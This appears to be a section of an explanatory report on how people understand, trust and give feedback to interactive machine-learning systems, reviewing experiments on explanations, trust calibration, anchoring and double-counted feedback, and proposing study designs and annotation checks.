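These experiments are large compared with most research on people and machine learning. *A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 71 evaluations from 2012 to 2020 and found a median of six participants. Only 14 percent of the papers measured whether people could understand why the system behaved as it did. A fifth gave user control as a reason for building the system, but only two studies measured whether users had control, and both relied on participants' comments.

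A few of the evaluations compared interactive explanations with static ones. In an experiment by Cheng and others, the interactive version increased both measured and self-reported understanding. This suggests that people learn more from interacting with an explanation than from reading it. But the participants explored the explanation without changing the model, so the result doesn't settle the question that the EluciDebug experiment left open.

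Tools for experts have even less evidence behind them. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) examined 52 papers on interactive charts that let specialists inspect and improve models. Every paper included a case study, but only 8 measured how well users performed, and only 19 described or quantified what a user's action did to the model or its training. Subramonyam and Hullman chose these papers for close reading, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field.

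They also found that several teams had the same few experts help design a tool and then judge it, and that many used datasets researchers already know well, such as handwritten digits. An expert who finds a known pattern in a familiar dataset shows that the tool can display it. Testing whether the tool helps people find something new, and does so on average, requires more cases and a comparison with what experts would do without the tool.

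Subramonyam and Hullman recommend that researchers report how long users needed to learn a tool, what confused them, when the tool failed, and how the model performed before and after users changed it. Researchers should also report how long they searched for the examples in the paper, because other users are unlikely to find many good examples quickly if the researchers needed weeks to find three.

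The four experiments used simple models or made-up rules, most of their participants were not machine learning specialists, and each participant took part in one session of less than an hour. Studies of tools for experts often used more realistic neural networks, but few measured what people learned. Neither kind of research shows whether taking part in training helps a specialist understand a large language model, or whether people remember a week later what they learned.

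### A study that separates seeing from editing

A new experiment with a program like EluciDebug could answer the question that the original experiment left open. It would randomly assign people to four groups, and everyone could label messages for 30 minutes.

| Group | Can see which words the program uses and how much they count | Can change them |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | No | No |
| Explanations | Yes | No |
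| Editing | No | Yes, by typing a word and choosing its folder and importance |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

After training, the program hides all explanations so the test measures what people remember rather than how well they read a chart. Each person then predicts how their own classifier will sort 20 new messages. The program selects five hockey messages that the classifier sorts correctly and five that it sorts incorrectly, and does the same for baseball. It leaves out messages on which the classifier is almost undecided. Someone who guesses, always answers "hockey" or knows only the true topics gets about 10 right.

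The researchers should commit to the 20 predictions as the main measure before they start. They can also ask people for the reason behind some of the answers, and ask which messages would change folder if a certain word counted for more. Before the test, each person rates how well they understand the program. The researchers should also report the classifiers' accuracy, because a more accurate classifier may make mistakes that are harder to predict.

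The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, and SD is the standard deviation of people's scores. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of d. Baer and colleagues treated 10 percentage points, or two more correct answers out of 20, as a difference that matters. Their largest standard deviation was about 24 points. With these values, n is 2 × 7.84 × 0.24² / 0.10², or 90.3, so the study needs 91 people per group, or 364 in total.

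The required sample size depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. Baer and colleagues had planned for 17.3 points, which would require only 47 people per group here. But scores with correct heatmaps varied more than the researchers had assumed, because some people learned the rule and others did not. This is probably part of why the comparison between 100 and 85 percent overlap was inconclusive.

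Using the EluciDebug result to choose the sample size would be worse. Its difference of 5.4 points combines the effects of explanations, editing and the chart that one group had during the test. With standard deviations of about 5, that difference suggests that 14 people per group are enough, but this would give the new study only about a one in five chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points.

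A team that cannot recruit 364 people could drop the group that edits without explanations and recruit 273. Comparing the remaining three groups would still show what explanations add to labeling and what editing adds to explanations. Testing whether explanations help more when people can also edit would require all four groups, with about 181 people in each (724 in total) to detect a difference of the same size.

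The researchers should also decide in advance what would count as failure. For example, they could decide that explanations have failed if the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain over labels only lies entirely below 10 points. With 91 people per group, the interval extends about 7 points to either side of the measured difference.

| Measured gain from explanations | 95% interval | Conclusion |
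|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −5 to 9 | Failure: a gain of 10 points is unlikely |
| 5 points | −2 to 12 | Inconclusive |
| 9 points | 2 to 16 | Explanations help, though perhaps by less than 10 points |

The same rule applies to the comparison between the group with both tools and the group with explanations only, which shows what editing adds. Researchers should not report a result in the middle row as showing that explanations have no effect. If the result is a failure but people with explanations rate their understanding higher than the others do, the explanations have made them more confident without making them better at predicting the model.

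## Testing people's trust and the quality of their feedback

Someone who corrects a model during training also forms an opinion of how good it is, and that opinion can affect the corrections. People who trust the model too much may confirm wrong answers, which then enter the training data as if someone had checked them. Those who trust it too little may change correct answers or stop giving feedback. Anyone who relies on human feedback should therefore test both how much people trust the model and how good their feedback is.

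### Matching trust to accuracy

*How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) warns that people can misuse a system if they trust it too much and stop using it if they trust it too little. In one case, train operators who distrusted automatic alarms switched them off, and accidents increased.

Trust calibration means matching people's trust to what a system can actually do. *CRiDiT* (2026), which presents software for testing this, measures the difference:

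gap = person's trust − system's trustworthiness

Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time and a person thinks it is right 92 percent of the time. The gap is 12 points, so with a threshold of 5 points, this person overtrusts the model. Someone who guesses 78 percent is well calibrated, and someone who guesses 60 percent undertrusts the model. A lower threshold suits riskier uses.

Many studies only ask people for an overall trust rating. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that a rating alone cannot show whether trust is calibrated, because calibration depends on how trust compares with the system's ability. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers vary how trustworthy the system is and measure how much people rely on it.

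The overall rate at which people accept a model's answers can mislead too. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. A person who accepts 80 of them at random looks well calibrated, but she will accept about 16 of the 20 wrong answers and reject about 16 of the 80 right ones. Researchers should therefore report how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

### Does correcting a model lower trust in it?

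In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan expected people to trust a system more if it improved after they corrected it. They had 153 people review 90 photographs in three rounds. The participants believed an AI had drawn boxes around the faces, but the researchers had prepared the boxes themselves, including incorrect ones in 18 of the photographs.

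Some participants only judged whether the system was right about each photograph. The others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told them that the system would learn from these corrections between rounds, but the corrections had no effect. Depending on the group, the system's accuracy rose from 70 to 90 percent, stayed at 80 percent or fell from 90 to 70 percent.

People who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, regardless of how its accuracy changed. Correcting boxes explained only about 4 percent of the variation in people's answers about accuracy and 5 percent in their answers about trust (generalized eta squared of 0.035 and 0.049).

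Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that corrections make mistakes more memorable, because people had to work on the photographs the system got wrong but could quickly confirm those it got right. But the people who made corrections also believed that the system was learning, and may have been disappointed in it. A lower estimate of accuracy is not necessarily worse. If a system is 80 percent accurate, an estimate of 79 percent from people who correct it is closer than an estimate of 86 percent from people who only judge it.

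Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tried to separate the effect of correcting a system from the effect of believing that it was updating. In a new version of the photograph experiment, some people corrected boxes and others only judged them, and in each group some believed that the system was updating and some did not. Two further experiments used text. In all three experiments, the system was 80 percent accurate in every round.

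| Experiment | People | Effect of giving more feedback on perceived accuracy | Effect on trust | Perceived accuracy over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 2020 | 153 | Lower (0.035) | Lower (0.049) | Actual accuracy varied |
| Photographs, 2026 | 107 | Not significant | Not significant | Fell (0.022) |
| Text, fixed order | 144 | Not significant | Not significant | Rose (0.166) |
| Text, varied order | 94 | Not significant | Not significant | Rose (0.045) |

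According to the paper's abstract, correcting boxes lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but the evidence from the new photograph experiment is weaker. The difference in perceived accuracy was borderline (reported p = 0.050), and trust did not differ significantly. The only significant difference was that people who corrected boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed (p = 0.037). Two of the four groups also reused data from 2020, so the experiment was not an independent replication.

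Believing that the system was updating made no detectable difference to any measure. But the people who were supposed to believe this rated the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback" at 4.71 out of 7, just above neutral, so a stronger belief might have had an effect.

### Objective and subjective feedback

In the text experiments, a classifier decided whether passages came from history or computer science textbooks, and showed the five words that contributed most to each decision. One group reviewed the results without giving feedback. Another corrected the subject and rated how relevant the words were, and a third could also change the list of words. These differences had no detectable effect on trust or perceived accuracy.

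Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference comes from how objective the feedback is. A face is either in a box or not, so correcting the box feels like repairing a faulty system. But people can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most, so editing the list may feel more like teaching the system to share their view.

This is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity separately from other features of the tasks. The text system gave explanations, while the boxes on the photographs explained very little. With the photographs, people also had to correct only the mistakes, but with the text they could edit the words for both right and wrong predictions. If extra work makes mistakes memorable, this difference alone could explain why trust fell in the 2020 photograph experiment and not in the text experiments.

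The text experiments could also have missed a real effect. If the effect on trust were as large as in 2020, a comparison between two groups of 48 people would detect it only about 60 percent of the time. With 31 people per group, as in the smaller experiment, the chance would be a little over 40 percent.

The changes over time are clearer. People thought the photograph system was getting worse and the text system was getting better, although neither system changed. The subjectivity of people's feedback cannot fully explain this, because the groups that gave the text system no feedback also thought it was improving. The explanations may have helped people accept its reasoning. The perceived improvement was smaller when the researchers varied the order of the passages. The original order may therefore have contributed, but the participants were also different.

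A fairer test would use the same photographs and drawing tool for both kinds of feedback. One group would correct boxes around faces, and another boxes around the most important part of each picture. Everyone would have to redraw the same number of boxes for right and wrong predictions. If only the people correcting faces lost trust, the explanation would have much better support.

### What people expect their corrections to do

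*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) found that feedback can also raise trust. Participants imagined sorting their boss's emails about hockey and baseball with the help of a classifier. In one experiment, 178 people used a weak classifier (76.5 percent accurate), and in the other, 180 used a strong one (94.4 percent accurate).

Each person reviewed 20 emails. Some gave no feedback, some confirmed or corrected the label, and some named the three words that should matter most. Half of each group saw the three words that had most influenced the classifier. The researchers told people that the classifier would not use their feedback until they had reviewed all 20 emails, so nobody's ratings depended on seeing it improve.

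With the weak classifier, both kinds of feedback increased trust, while explanations reduced it and made people more frustrated. The highlighted words often exposed the classifier's poor reasoning. It got almost a quarter of emails wrong, so people's lower trust may have been better calibrated, and a drop in trust alone is not a good reason to remove explanations.

With the strong classifier, neither giving feedback nor seeing explanations had a clear overall effect on trust. But people who had to name important words without seeing an explanation trusted the classifier less than people who gave no feedback and saw no explanations. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may not want to give detailed feedback without knowing why the model needs it.

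Objectivity alone does not easily explain these results. Whether an email is about hockey usually has a right answer, yet correcting the labels raised trust in the weak classifier. The wording of the questions may matter more. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people would trust the model to sort their boss's emails, and people could answer with the coming update in mind. Honeycutt and colleagues asked about the system's performance.

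Answers to another question in the email experiment support this reading. People who named important words for the weak classifier rated its ability to distinguish the two sports lower than people who gave no feedback did. Giving feedback may therefore make people more critical of the current model and more hopeful about the next one. Researchers can measure these effects separately by asking people how accurate they think the model is now and how accurate they expect it to be after the update.

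After the 20 emails, people predicted how the weak classifier would now label an email it had got wrong earlier. The table shows how many expected the label to be right this time.

| | No feedback | Corrected labels | Named important words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63% | 80% | 90% |
| Explanation | 43% | 86% | 73% |

People who had corrected this email could reasonably expect a better answer, since their correction would be added to the training data. But 53 percent of people who had given no feedback also expected the error to disappear. Of these 60 people, 17 thought the model would learn from its mistakes by itself, and only 13 percent explained that the model had nothing to learn from. One participant wrote that "it would take what it did wrong, learn from it."

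People also expected similar improvement from both classifiers, with average ratings of 5.2 and 5.0 on a seven-point scale from "much worse" to "much better." When the researchers later applied the feedback, the gains were very different.

| Classifier | Before feedback | With corrected labels | With important words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Strong | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

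A gain of 0.7 percentage points means one more correct email in about 140. Someone who had just labeled 20 emails for the strong classifier would probably not notice the gain and might conclude that the system had ignored their feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend explaining in advance how the model will use feedback and how accurate it could become.

### Does it matter when people see the mistakes?

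An early run of mistakes might make people distrust a model for the rest of a session, while an early run of good answers might make them careless. Either could make their feedback worse. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues tested this in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), with 713 people in two experiments modeled on explanatory interactive learning.

Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box around the region that had supposedly led a classifier to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The first experiment had 359 participants and 40 photographs, and 60 percent of the boxes were correct. In one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40 percent in the first half to 80 percent in the second. In another it fell from 80 to 40 percent, and in the third it stayed at 60 percent.

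The order hardly affected the quality of people's feedback. Their boxes covered an average of 75 or 76 percent of the correct area in all three groups. Trust ratings were also nearly identical.

The clearest effect appeared when the photograph was difficult and the model's box was wrong. People who had seen most of the mistakes early placed boxes that overlapped the model's by 19 percent on average, compared with 24 percent in the other two groups. Perfect answers would have overlapped by about 12.5 percent, because half of the model's wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face and the rest missed it completely. Seeing most of the mistakes early therefore made people slightly less likely to follow the model when it was wrong.

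The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions. In the first session, the model was right 40, 60 or 80 percent of the time. The researchers then pretended to update it with everyone's feedback. All participants saw the same second session, in which the model was right 60 percent of the time.

In the first session, people agreed more with the more accurate models. In the second, agreement was almost the same in all three groups, at 63, 62 and 61 percent. Pesenti and colleagues suggest people may reset their expectations when they know a model has changed. The accuracy of participants' feedback averaged 78 percent in every group, and the groups differed only slightly in their accuracy on wrong boxes.

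The results on order are reassuring, but these experiments cannot show whether giving feedback changes trust, because everyone gave it. The feedback was also less accurate when correction was most needed. In the first experiment, people's boxes covered 80 percent of the correct area when the model's box was right but only 69 percent when it was wrong. The model's box may have influenced people, or they may have had trouble moving it precisely in six seconds. Including a group that placed boxes without a suggestion could have shown which explanation was right.

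An earlier experiment found clearer effects of order. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021), Nourani, Roy and colleagues had 110 students use a video search tool to check whether cooks were following kitchen rules, such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards." Four rules involved things the tool recognized well, such as carrots, and four involved things it recognized badly, such as pineapples.

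Students who began with the tool's strengths gave more wrong answers about the rules than those who began with its weaknesses, but the latter group underestimated how well the tool recognized the things it was good at. The order accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in each measure, after setting aside the effects of the experiment's other conditions. Showing explanations did not remove either effect.

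Pesenti and colleagues note two differences that may explain the contrast. The students chose which videos to inspect and could not correct the tool. Someone with a good first impression could accept the search results and move on, whereas the people moving boxes had to respond to every photograph. Checking 30 videos was also harder than looking for one face. That difference in difficulty would fit the finding that order affected agreement mainly on difficult photographs, but no experiment has compared the two tasks directly.

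The practical risk is therefore probably greatest when checking takes effort and people can skip it. Someone reviewing a model's long reports may be more like the students than like the people who confirmed or moved a box.

### When people repeat the model's own noise

Even careful people can give misleading feedback if they have already seen what the model learned from its training data. Suppose a program predicts star ratings from product reviews. By chance, the few training reviews that contain the word "blue" all have five stars, so the program estimates a 0.8 probability that "blue" is useful for predicting ratings. A person with no opinion about the word sees this estimate and agrees with it.

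The person has added no information. But if the program treats the answer as independent evidence, it counts the same few reviews twice. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and combining two independent pieces of evidence this strong gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. The program then assigns a higher probability to a coincidence, which is a form of overfitting.

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, propose dividing out what the program showed. Expressed in odds, the rule is

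person's own evidence = odds the person reports / odds the program showed

In the example, this gives 4/4, or 1, so the program leaves its estimate at 0.8. If the person had reported 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, the result would be 9/4, or 2.25. The program would multiply its original odds of 4 by 2.25 to get odds of 9, which is a probability of 0.9, the same as the person's answer. Without the correction, it would multiply 4 by 9 to get odds of 36, which is a probability of about 0.97.

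To test the method, the researchers trained a program on 500 reviews of kitchen products and asked people to indicate with sliders how relevant 70 keywords were to the ratings. They analyzed the answers of 45 of the 48 participants. The sliders started at the program's estimates for 22 of them and at zero for the other 23.

For both "best" and "heavy," people who saw the program's estimate gave answers that were closer to it, on average, than those of people who did not. The estimate for "best" was 0.89, and the average answer was 0.90 among people who saw it and 0.80 among those who did not. For "heavy," the estimate was 0.20, and the averages were 0.36 and 0.52, respectively.

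The table shows the mean squared error on 4,649 reviews that the program had not used for training. Lower is better.

| Feedback | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.835 |
| From people who did not see the estimates | 1.749 |
| From people who saw them, without correction | 1.744 |
| From people who saw them, with correction | 1.705 |

The correction lowered the error for all 22 people who had seen the estimates. Their feedback was useful even without the correction, though double counting made it less useful.

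The formula assumes that people perfectly combine their own knowledge with the program's estimate, but the answers for "best" suggest that they don't. Going from 0.89 to 0.90 implies that people had almost no evidence of their own, yet the group that saw no estimate was fairly sure that the word mattered. The correction may therefore discard some of what people know. Daee and colleagues acknowledge that people are not fully rational and that a slider's starting position can influence them.

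A simpler remedy is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the model's. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labeled text in several languages, annotators saw a language model's labels only after making their own first judgments. They could then compare the two and look for things they had missed. This takes more work than confirming a model's suggestions, but it preserves an independent answer and doesn't require assumptions about how people reason.

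### Checks to build into a project

A project can test people's feedback by mixing in examples with known answers. It should score each person separately on cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong, because someone who always clicks "correct" on a model with 80 percent accuracy would score 80 percent overall without catching any mistakes. Teams can similarly test the people who approve an agent's changes by planting faulty requests.

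Honeycutt and colleagues excluded people who judged fewer than 75 percent of either kind correctly. A person had to catch at least 14 of the 18 wrong photographs, and someone guessing at random would have about a 1.5 percent chance of doing so. Scores from only a few items are much less reliable. A person who catches 9 of 10 known mistakes could have a true detection rate from about 56 to nearly 100 percent.

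Good items also require people to look at the evidence. Nourani and colleagues included the rule that employees wash their hands immediately after entering the kitchen. It sounds true, but in the videos the staff did not always follow it, and six people failed this check. For subjective tasks, a team can repeat some items later to see whether people answer consistently.

Each person should see the examples in a different random order. People will still form first impressions, but these won't all be the same, so their effects are more likely to cancel out across people. If impressions carry over between sessions, Pesenti and colleagues suggest recruiting different people for each one.

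Active learning can distort people's trust because the model selects examples it is uncertain about. If it is right 95 percent of the time overall but only 60 percent of the time on those examples, people who see only those will probably undertrust it. The randomly chosen examples that reveal confident mistakes also help prevent this, if the team reports the model's accuracy on them separately.

**Held-out data.** The final test needs examples that have not influenced the model or the people correcting it. Daee and colleagues point out that a validation set effectively becomes training data once people change the model in response to the validation results. A team can let people see the validation score while they work, but it should keep a separate test set hidden until the end.

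The people who label the test set should not see the model's answers either. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, in which those who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them. When language models were evaluated against these annotations, their F1 scores on some labels were as much as 0.56 higher than against annotations made without suggestions. The suggestions did not make people faster but made them more confident, so only asking annotators how sure they were would not have revealed the problem.

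People should be able to see what their corrections changed. After an update, for example, the program might display "Your 20 corrections changed 14 of 200 test predictions, 11 for the better and 3 for the worse." If the update has not happened yet, or the feedback is only for quality control, the program should tell them.

The message has to come from a real comparison between the old and new models. In the 2020 photograph experiment, the system ignored everyone's corrections, but people who saw its accuracy rise were more convinced that it was using their corrections than people who saw it stay the same. The difference was fairly large, at 0.725 standard deviations. Once people act on the results, those 200 predictions also become validation data, so they cannot serve as the final test.

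The same update is a good time to check whether people's trust matches the model's accuracy. Before people see the new results, the team can ask them how many of the next 100 randomly chosen answers they expect to be right, then compare their estimates with the actual number. If someone expects 95 and the model gets 82 right, showing that person some of the 18 mistakes is more useful than asking for another trust rating.
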